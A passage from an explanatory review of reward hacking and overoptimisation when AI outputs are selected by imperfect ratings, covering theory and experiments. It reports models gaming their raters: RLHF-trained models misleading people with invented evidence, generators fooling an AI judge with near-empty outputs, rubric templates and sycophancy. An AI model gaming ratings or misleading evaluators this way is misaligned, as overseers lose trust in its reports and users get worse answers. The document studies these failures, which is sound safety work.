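An ordinary sample of plans would show little sign of the problem. With b = 4 and η = 1, the covariance of quality and error is −0.3, which still leaves a correlation of about 0.65 between rating and quality. As selection becomes stricter, the average quality of the plans that pass rises from 1 to about 3.6 when a little over 1% pass. It then falls to about 1 when one in 1,000 passes and about 0.04 when three in 10,000 pass.

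At a given threshold, quality falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, as Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude, which is the reverse of what happens with independent errors. At a threshold of 100 with η = 1, average quality is about 1/10,000 for b = 3 and about 1/1,000,000 for b = 4. But only a hundredth as many plans pass with the lighter tail, because the fraction that pass a high threshold is also about (η/m)^(b−1), the same expression as average quality. If the laboratory keeps one plan in a million, average quality is about a millionth in both cases, so the heavier tail has no advantage at equal selection pressure.

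### Features that compete for a budget

These examples assume that quality and error are dependent, and a limited budget can create that dependence. Suppose the overseer rates only some of the many features that matter in a plan. If the features compete for money or time, a generator can raise the rating by moving resources away from the unrated ones. The error then grows because the plan's quality falls.

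Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a model of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A state of the world has several attributes, and a person's utility rises strictly with each of them. An AI maximises a score that depends on only some of these attributes and rises with each one it includes. A constraint limits which states are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows.

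Their first theorem is that if the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every unscored attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the AI could lower an unscored attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a scored one, which would increase its score, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, so the best feasible state has each attribute at 5, for a total utility of 20. If the system's score includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with those two at about 7.1 and the others at zero, for a total utility of about 14.1.

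Optimising this score can still help at first. Suppose revenue and engagement, the scored attributes, start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being start at about 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. Moving resources toward revenue and engagement raises the total until all four attributes reach 5, and lowers it after that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall when they ran the example, and every choice of two scored attributes eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

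This loss occurs because the features trade off against each other, not just because the rating is incomplete. When the overseer could judge only feasibility, selecting by the rating never made the average plan worse, because usefulness was independent of feasibility.

Under their second theorem, if the unscored attributes can fall far enough, every incomplete score guarantees an unlimited loss exactly when no attribute can rise or fall without limit while total utility stays above some fixed level. Suppose there are two attributes, utility is their sum, and the sum can be at most 10. The AI can raise one and lower the other forever while utility stays at 10, so the condition fails and the person loses nothing. If each further cut to an attribute hurts more than the one before, as cuts to food or sleep do, the condition can hold and the loss has no limit.

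A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post found the first theorem unsurprising and possibly misleading, because the resource assumption seems to rule out joint gains. In the real world, someone who has been sleeping on the floor for no reason can move to the bed and be better off in every respect, a more efficient design can improve several things at once, and two countries can negotiate and avoid a war. Another reader answered that every improvement uses some resource, if only the computation needed to find it. The commenter replied that the model requires a stronger assumption, that such joint gains don't exist.

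The objection holds for states that already use the whole budget, where raising one attribute must lower another. But the constraint in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is an upper limit, and the starting state may be well below it. The AI can then raise some attributes without lowering others until it reaches the limit, so joint gains delay the loss but do not prevent it. The theorems do not address how long the delay lasts, which matters a great deal to a laboratory that compares a few hundred plans. A search through a fixed generator's plans may never reach the limit, and if competent researchers' plans tend to be better in every respect, highly rated plans may also do well on the features the overseer ignores.

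### When can no improvement in the rating do harm?

A stricter standard for a rating is that no increase in it should ever come with a fall in quality. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study when a pair of reward functions meets it. A reward function assigns a value to each action an agent takes in each situation, and a policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing those actions. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

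J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards of a policy. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable. One may treat two policies as equal where the other prefers one of them, but they may never disagree outright.

In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each room is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the robot's and owner's rewards are an unhackable pair, because no set of rooms scores higher than another for the robot but lower for the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone, while the owner would rather have the other two rooms cleaned.

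Small errors in the weights can be harmless too. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, but the robot's reward values them equally. The robot always prefers two rooms to one, and so does the owner, since any two rooms are worth at least 2.5 and no single room is worth more than 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the robot still prefers the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, when the owner would prefer the kitchen alone.

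These cases are no longer safe once the robot may act at random. For example, under the reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom, a robot that cleans the attic half the time, and nothing else, earns an average of 0.5, and it also earns an average of 0.5 for the owner. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 under this reward and 1 for the owner. The two reward functions rank these robots in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable.

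Skalse and colleagues prove in general that, over the set of all random policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, so it is linear in those frequencies. Unless the two rewards rank all policies alike or one is constant, some change in the frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other. A policy whose frequencies can shift in every direction can always make a small change of this kind. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy does not avoid the problem.

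Useful unhackable pairs can exist when the set of policies is finite, because there are gaps between the policies. Skalse and colleagues stated this for any finite set, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the result by requiring that the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line. If they do, every reward function that is not constant ranks the policies in order along the line, in one direction or the other, so any two such functions give either the same ranking or opposite rankings. The paper also extends the theory to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of the world. The impossibility result has a counterpart for these agents, but the guarantee for finite sets does not.

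For a laboratory choosing from a fixed list of plans, a rating is unhackable if it never puts a worse plan above a better one. Almost no real rating meets that standard, but selection often works well anyway. If quality and error are independent and normal and the rating's correlation with quality is 0.8, the overseer ranks about one pair of plans in five in the wrong order, yet average quality still rises as selection gets stronger. A rating fails the definition if any change to the distribution of plans could be harmful, but best-of-n moves the distribution along only one path. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative, and suggest studying when hackable rewards are safe with high probability or under limited optimisation.

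## Measured divergence in language models

The mathematics allows almost any outcome, from steady improvement to serious harm, so only experiments can show how selection works with real ratings. Nobody can look up an output's true quality V, and paying people to grade thousands of outputs at every level of selection pressure would cost too much. Researchers therefore choose a second score, the gold reward, to stand in for V, then optimise the rating and measure how the gold reward changes.

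### A reward model in place of people

In 2022, Gao and colleagues ran an experiment whose design later studies followed. Their generators were GPT-3 models fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human overseer and treated its score as the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Then they optimised each small model's rating, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward.

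The gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting distribution. Measured from its starting value, the gold reward closely followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the method and the reward model. α describes how fast optimisation pays off at first, and β how fast the gains erode. If quality and error were independent and normal, β for best-of-n would be close to zero.

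The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. A search whose gold reward peaked at 19 outputs would therefore lose all its gains at about 8,000 outputs. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

Both formulas are empirical, and neither can hold for every d. The second has an infinite slope at d = 0. The first falls without limit as d grows, although expected quality under best-of-n must approach the average quality of the highest-rated outputs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 outputs, but it also predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000 well. They found no satisfactory formula for the rating itself, which grew roughly in proportion to d.

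Larger reward models were harder to overoptimise. β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, and under reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted every size. A larger reward model therefore helped by lowering β, which makes the peak later and higher.

More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones did not help.

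The generator's size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between rating and gold reward was almost the same. They tried only these two sizes, so they could have missed a trend.

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, but the two methods reach fairly similar gold rewards at equal ratings. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between rating and gold reward but reaches a higher peak gold reward. Most of these training runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it did not change the gold reward at a given divergence, so its effect resembled stopping early.

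### What kind of error could cause the decline

Independent normal errors never make quality fall as selection gets stronger, so they cannot explain the decline. This holds even if ratings are noisier on some prompts than on others. Best-of-n compares outputs for the same prompt, so quality would still rise on each prompt and therefore on average.

Independent errors with a heavy tail could make true quality rise and then fall. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the ratings of two openly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. They collected ratings of 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and Starling's ratings of 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat.

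The smaller model's ratings of random strings and Starling's ratings of Llama's texts were both approximately normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's ratings of random strings was ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the ratings of Llama's texts, since nobody would deploy a model that generates random tokens.

Sampling rarely produces extreme ratings, so the researchers also ran a search algorithm that changes tokens to raise Starling's rating. The highest-rated string it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary output, but the probability of Llama writing it was only about e^(−1,340). A generator that produced this string 1% of the time and otherwise wrote as Llama does would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama and an average rating only 0.02 higher. If an overseer instead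 accepted only the highest-rated one in about 630,000 of Llama's texts, the divergence would be the same but the average rating would rise far more.

These measurements concern the rating U, not the residual X. A light-tailed rating could still hide heavy-tailed errors if extreme errors and extreme quality cancelled out, but Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. If the errors do have a light tail, that leaves dependence between error and quality as the natural explanation. To see why, write the reweighting factor e^(λU) as e^(λV)·e^(λX). If X is independent of V, the second factor has the same average at every level of quality and cancels, so that

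E_λ[V] = E₀[V·e^(λV)] / E₀[e^(λV)],

provided the averages are finite. This is exactly the result of reweighting by true quality, and it never falls as λ grows. Training that reached the reweighted distribution could therefore lower quality only if the errors depended on quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that outputs with large errors have features that are bad by the true standard.

The argument is slightly weaker for best-of-n and thresholds. In Neyman's unlabelled mixture of precise and noisy trials, the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, yet as the threshold rises, average quality above it dips from about 0.60 to 0.58 before climbing again. Kwa and colleagues also mention two other explanations. A better search might find heavy tails in the open reward models, or OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors that the open ones lack. They did not test the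 models in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so both remain possible.

### How much quality the comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of training data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. Besides the limit that the KL divergence K places on any gain in quality, they derived a limit from the number of comparisons, M. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain in average quality is at most

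σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The second limit comes from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. In this model the comparisons give no information about any other response, so the overseer can expect only average quality from the rest. At best, selection finds the highest-quality response among the 2pM, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

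An overseer can come close to this limit by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking. The best relevant response is then worth about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))). Because log √M is half of log M, this value is within a factor of about √2 of the limit for a fixed p and a large M.

Quality therefore grows very slowly with data. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit they set by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Selection pressure should grow only logarithmically with the data. Raising K above log(pM) brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

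To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each trained model, they then searched n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. For the smallest model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

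A line in log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and for the smallest model the two fits could not be told apart. For the two larger models, the square-root form fitted significantly better when the labels had no noise. When the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels, every fit became slightly worse and the square-root form's advantage was no longer clear. Reweighting gave nearly the same results as best-of-n.

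This experiment measures the peak gain, which someone would get by stopping the search at the right point. That peak can rise steadily with more data even if quality declines beyond it in every search. The researchers also added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 separate pairs for each, whereas the theoretical ranking compares every pair in one set. The good fit supports the formula as a description of how reward models generalise to new prompts, but does not confirm the mechanism in the proof.

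### Searches checked against correct answers

Some tasks have answers that a program can check, so the gold reward need not come from a model. In October 2026, Gui and colleagues used public data on five such tasks: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. The data contained 32 responses per prompt from four language models. The researchers applied 13 reward models to each task, which gave 65 pairs of task and reward model.

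For each pair, the researchers compared the four highest-rated responses to a prompt with the average of all 32. In 59 of the 65 pairs, the top four were correct at least as often as the average. The six exceptions were all in programming. As a check on the method, they tried a crude rule that favours long answers, and its top four were worse than average on all five tasks.

Only one of the six exceptions had a clear rise followed by a fall. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by n = 32. In three others, selection did clear harm from the start. For example, choosing the program that InternLM2-7B rated highest out of 32 gave a correct program 17.1 percentage points less often than choosing at random. The evidence for a decline was weaker in the last two cases.

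In these failures, the ratings were poor overall, not just at the top. The six reward models ranked a correct program above an incorrect one between 39% and 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted which pairs were at risk almost as well as the check on the top four did. Gui and colleagues' simulations showed that a rating with good overall accuracy can fail at the top, but their real data contain no clear example.

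The incorrect programs ranked near the top were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to run without syntax errors, define the requested function and include documentation, but they less often contained examples or tests. A reward model that selects well among one model's programs may also do poorly with another's. Eurus's top four were 13 percentage points better than average for programs by Llama 3 8B and 12.7 points worse than average for those by Claude 3 Haiku.

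Gui and colleagues also ran a larger search in mathematics, with 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and to each of 1,319 easier problems. Four reward models rated the answers. When the reward models received both question and answer, none of the eight combinations of reward model and problem set showed a statistically clear decline.

Removing the question changed the result for one combination, the reward model Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500. The best number of answers to compare (n) dropped from 64 to 4, and accuracy fell by 6 percentage points between n = 4 and n = 256. With the question included, accuracy had fallen by only half a point after its peak at n = 64, well within the margin of error.

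Two further tests count against the explanation that a reward model cannot judge an answer without the question. Replacing the question with a note that it had been omitted moved the peak to 96, and pairing each answer with the wrong question moved it to 16, but neither produced a clear decline. In the failing case, the researchers had also presented the answer as if the user had written it, which may have confused the reward model. The reward model's top 1% of answers in that case were shorter than the rest and 2.6 percentage points less likely to have a final answer in a box. The checker looked for boxed answers, so missing boxes may account for part of the fall in accuracy.

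### Training on rubrics and surface features

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the rating is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on rubrics for medical and scientific questions, using a cheap judge's ratings. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one both graded answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge came from a different company and was about 20 times as expensive, and its score was the gold score.

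On medical questions, the largest model's two scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then fell to about 28% by step 600, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. The fall was much larger on science questions, where the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and dropped to about 46% by step 600. The smaller models' gold scores also fell in both subjects.

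When the weaker judge erred, it was almost always too lenient. At step 600 on medical questions, it accepted 41.5% of the criteria when the stronger judge rejected them, and the reverse happened for only 2.5%. By then many answers consisted of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to the science questions ran to the maximum length. Yang and colleagues attribute this to general criteria such as "well-organized", which recur across many prompts and can be satisfied by a template whatever its content. Most of these results come from a single training run for each setting.

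Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used a much cruder rating. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it only for citing cases, using legal terms and writing at length, whether or not its answer was correct. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072.

Nearly all of this loss came from missing answers. The model was instructed to end each response with a line stating yes or no, and the share of responses with such a line fell from 90% to 11%. When the model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, but the 66% is based on only about 35 answers. The responses had also grown to fill the 256-token limit, so many may have been cut off before the final line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model had learned to avoid answering or ran out of tokens.

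The size of the loss depends on how we score a missing answer. Accuracy counts it as an error. If a correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, the average score falls only from about 0.10 to 0.03. A user who needs an answer is much worse off either way, but the experiment is weak evidence that optimisation made the model's legal reasoning worse.

### Why some gold scores peak and others keep rising

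| Experiment | Rating | Gold score | Optimisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reward models, 3M to 3B parameters | 6B reward model | Best-of-n up to 60,000; training | Rise, then fall |
| Aouad and colleagues | Reward models, 0.6B to 4B | 70B reward model | Best-of-n up to 8,192; reweighting | Peak rises with more comparisons |
| Gui and colleagues, five tasks | 13 reward models | Automatic checks | Best-of-n up to 32 | Top-rated responses worse than average in 6 of 65 pairs |
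| Gui and colleagues, mathematics | Four reward models | Known answers | Best-of-n up to 256 | No clear decline when the question is included |
| Yang and colleagues | Rubric with a cheap judge | Stronger judge | Training, 600 steps | Rise, then fall |
| Sahoo and Shenk | Citations, legal terms and length | Known answers | Training, 476 steps | Large fall in accuracy |

Part of the disagreement arises because the searches differed in size. Best-of-32 has a KL divergence of about 2.5 nats, best-of-256 about 4.5 and best-of-60,000 about 10. A fault confined to the top thousandth of ratings would affect about 3% of searches through 32 responses and almost every search through 60,000. The flat or rising curves in mathematics therefore do not rule out a decline in larger searches. But search size does not explain the failures in programming, which appeared within 32 programs and, for four of the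 six reward models, with only two.

How well a reward model can recognise a good output depends on the task. Of the 13 reward models that did well in mathematics, several could not tell correct programs from incorrect ones. Gao and colleagues' smallest reward models were also very weak by current standards, and Sahoo and Shenk's rating did not measure correctness. Strong selection on such ratings adds little quality beyond the easy early gains.

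Training can also move further from the original generator than best-of-n, which can choose only among outputs that the original generator produces. Training changes the generator, samples from the changed version and repeats, so an initially rare habit, such as filling an answer with empty headings, can become normal within a few hundred steps. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, but only with the logarithm of n under best-of-n. Their comparison at equal ratings suggests that training is not inherently more harmful, since it reached a higher peak gold score. Training is still risky because developers can easily continue well past that peak.

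Finally, the gold scores measure different things. A mathematics checker tests whether the final answer is right, regardless of how well the explanation is written. A reward model or an AI judge scores the whole text, so its score can fall when answers become repetitive, even if their facts are unchanged. No experiment in the table varies the task, the range, the method and the gold score separately, so we cannot say how much each contributes to the differences.

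### When the gold score comes from a model

A gold model makes mistakes of its own. Let its score be G = V + Y, where Y is its error. Under reweighting, the covariance rule gives the rate at which true quality changes:

Cov(V, U) = Cov(G, U) − Cov(Y, U).

The experiment measures only the first term on the right. If the gold model tends to overrate the same outputs as the rating does, the second covariance is positive and the experiment overstates the benefit of optimisation.

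Such shared errors are likely when one model learns from the other. Gao and colleagues trained their small reward models on the gold model's labels, so if the gold model overvalued confident prose, the small ones would tend to do the same. Optimisation would then raise both scores without improving the answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people want, and that because of correlation between reward models, the results might not carry over to real settings.

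Conversely, G could fall while V held steady if the gold model increasingly underrated the outputs that optimisation favours. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall as the other rises, but they concede that a bias that changes with the style of the answers could. The templates and overlong answers suggest that the measured decline was at least partly real. Using a judge from another company also makes shared errors less likely, but both judges applied the same criteria, so neither score would reveal a fault in those criteria.

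These researchers trained only generators with at most 8 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to manipulate a rating deliberately, and warned that their fitted curves might fail for models that can. The method also needs a gold model that is more accurate than the rating, and in each case the researchers could use a larger or more expensive one. A laboratory that already rates its research plans with the best available model has no better model to check the ratings against.

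## Ratings given by people and by AI judges

An overseer's random mistakes do less damage than consistent ones. A tired reader who skips a paragraph makes an error that the next reader probably won't repeat, so averaging m independent readings divides the variance of such errors by m. A generator also cannot learn to cause them. But if most readers slightly overrate long answers, averaging does not remove that error, and both selection and training will favour length. To find out which kind of error real overseers make, researchers need tasks with known answers, where they can check whether the answers people approve are correct.

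### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a language model's answer was right. Some people judged answers to questions about long passages, and others judged programs. The researchers checked these verdicts against the known answers, for models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

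Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and 18.3 points for the programs.

Suppose half of all answers are correct, people accept 80% of the correct ones, and the false positive rate rises from 40% to 64%. Approval then rises from 60% to 72%, while the share of approved answers that are correct falls from 67% to 56%.

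The trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests people thought to run. Nobody had told the models to mislead. These tricks work on many readers, so selecting plans by rating can favor them. However, the models were small by current standards, and a reader with a day to check the work would have caught more of the errors.

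The timing of a rating matters as well as the time spent on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied AI advisers, such as a shopping assistant whose customers rate the conversation before they have used what they bought. Training on those immediate ratings taught the assistant to describe products too favourably, which raised customers' satisfaction but left them worse off. Collecting ratings after customers had seen a simulated outcome largely removed the incentive to do this. An overseer of research plans also rates them before seeing the results, which may take months to arrive.

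Public leaderboards show both kinds of error. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high by luck. More votes would shrink that error but would not remove the advantage of a chatty style. Meta described the variant it entered publicly as optimised for conversation.

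### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is the best-documented of these features. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed the human comparisons used to train reward models and found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred.

The researchers also used 266 common misconceptions to test a preference model (another name for a reward model) from Anthropic's training of Claude 2. It scored a sycophantic answer above a bare truthful correction about 95% of the time. When the truthful answer also explained the mistake helpfully, the sycophantic one still scored higher nearly half the time on the hardest misconceptions. Best-of-n with this model gave more sycophantic answers than best-of-n with a version prompted to favour truth. However, some kinds of sycophancy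 became rarer as n grew, and the covariance rule allows for changes in either direction.

A later study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including actions that involved deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic answers made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. The participants still rated those answers as better and trusted them more. Answers about a quarrel can't be checked as a program can, so these ratings are weaker evidence of error than a high rating for a wrong program. But when someone wants good advice and rates flattery highly, the residual is still large.

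OpenAI encountered this problem in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account, describes a model that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions to please users. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believed that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

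The checks before launch did not stop OpenAI from releasing a sycophantic model. Automated evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the evaluation and trial results.

ChatGPT's users give so many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that random error in the average must be close to zero, but averaging did not reduce their shared preference for responses that agreed with them. The user trial could not reveal this bias either, because the trial also measured approval. The only warning came from testers who were judging something other than approval.

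### Features that AI judges overrate

AI judges are cheaper than people and don't tire, but they favor different features in an answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) exaggerated one feature of an answer at a time: its length, its use of lists and headings, its jargon, its flattery or its vagueness. Preference models chose the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time, and they disagreed with human raters in about 40% of cases. On average, these features had a correlation of 0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. A generator trained on the reward model would therefore learn to use more of these features, which people slightly dislike.

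An answer's tone can also affect an AI judge's rating. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) added phrases expressing certainty or doubt to answers without changing their substance. Every judge they tested, including GPT-4o, changed some of its verdicts, and the judges penalised doubt most. If such a judge selects plans, a plan that includes what might go wrong can lose to an equally good plan that leaves it out.

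Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, suggest that optimisation finds these features so readily because a single score has to combine many standards, and it reflects easily measured traits such as length better than it reflects sound reasoning. Adding headings is also easier for a generator than reasoning better. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't predict which traits a given judge will overrate.

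A generator trained against an AI judge can learn to produce only outputs that exploit a flaw in the judge. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe such a run in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judge, a language model with 72 billion parameters, checked whether each solution matched a reference answer. During training, the generator's outputs shrank to a few words, such as "Thought process:", with no solution after them, and the judge kept marking them correct. In further tests, even a lone colon could get a correct mark from several judges. Testing the judge on ordinary solutions would have missed the flaw, because they would not include answers like these.

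The templates in Yang and colleagues' rubric experiment were a milder case of the same thing, as was the prompt in Wahi's production case, which copied the judge's vocabulary. Wahi adds that a trick that gets into a shared prompt affects every later answer written under it, although people can at least read the prompt and remove the trick.

Many AI judges change their verdict when the order of the two answers is reversed. This fault behaves more like noise, because a generator cannot control the order. A laboratory can run every comparison in both orders and average the results.

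### Judging research proposals

Plans have no answer key, so tests of how well AI judges rate them rely on expert opinion. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten researchers in AI safety to score 135 research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (typical of a full-time researcher). The researchers read the proposals in sets of three, and four researchers read each proposal. They scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

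The experts' initial preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% when counting only judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident. Neither discussion nor restricting to confident judgments was enough alone. Revised judgments with weak or medium confidence agreed with other people's less than half the time.

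Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to classify the causes of disagreement. More readers would help with only some of these causes.

| Cause of disagreement | Share | Would more readers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about how experiments would turn out | 23% | Only if their mistakes are independent |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | No, it depends on whose priorities define quality |
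| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Yes |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% | Yes, if another reader does |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Not much |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Not much |
| Other | 19% | Unknown |

Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for the benchmark. In each pair, one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart after discussion, and that researcher's preference became the label. They estimated human accuracy on these pairs at 77% by drawing a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the labeller, then checking which proposal scored higher. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement with the label was 83%. One person supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark partly measures how well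 a judge predicts that person's preferences.

Of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the labels most often, at 60%, and the lowest score was 41%. Guessing on 92 pairs has a standard error of about 5 points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would also be expected to score about 60%. Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers over two orders and two versions of the prompt, which somewhat reduces the effect of chance. Fable 5's accuracy also rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, which is better evidence that it was not guessing.

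Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were at the frontier on general agentic benchmarks, but both scored near chance when Baig and colleagues tested them, at 51% and 48%. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the benchmark with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it, as Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* So the gains that newer models have made in mathematics and programming have not carried over to this task. A below-chance score could be bad luck, since a guesser scores under 40% about one time in forty. If it is more than luck, the model is detecting a real difference between the proposals but drawing the opposite conclusion from it.

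Fable 5's results include a clear example of such a misreading. Baig and colleagues had Opus 4.6 write the proposals in answer to questions, and 74 of the pairs compare proposals written for different questions. With the questions visible, Fable 5 was right on 69% of those pairs but only 31% of the 18 pairs written for the same question. Other researchers agreed with the labels on 82% of those 18. Nearly half of Fable 5's explanations for the 18 pairs relied on how closely a proposal answered the question, which judges had been instructed to disregard. Hiding the question raised its accuracy to 47% and the average of five leading models by 17 points.

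There are only eighteen of these pairs, but they are the ones that resemble a search. A laboratory that asks for a thousand plans to solve one problem is comparing answers to a single question, and a generator can easily learn to repeat the question's wording.

Baig and colleagues also asked the AI judges separately which proposal was more novel. Their answers agreed well with the researchers' preferences but were unrelated to the judges' own overall choices, so the judges weren't using this helpful information when they chose.

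### Pairwise accuracy and the highest-rated plans

Pairwise accuracy translates into a correlation if rating and quality are jointly normal. The chance of ordering a random pair correctly is then

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

where ρ is their correlation. An accuracy of 60% means a correlation of 0.31, and 77% means 0.75. Under this model, the best of 1,000 plans would be about 1.0 standard deviation above average with the weaker judge and 2.4 with the stronger one. Even a poor judge would be worth using.

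An accuracy score does not guarantee that this model holds. In the earlier example with one deceptive plan in a hundred, the overseer correctly orders 96% of pairs of unequal quality, yet the highest-rated of 100 plans does harm on average. A pairwise test weights every pair equally, but the result of a large search depends almost entirely on the few plans rated highest.

The two proposals in each TASTE pair must have scores at least two points apart, so no pair compares a 4 with a 5. The benchmark therefore tests whether a judge can tell a good proposal from a weak one, but not whether it can pick the best of several good ones. Only eight of its 50 proposals received a 4 or a 5 from the labeller. If a fault affected one proposal in a thousand, a random sample of 50 would have about a 5% chance of including an example.

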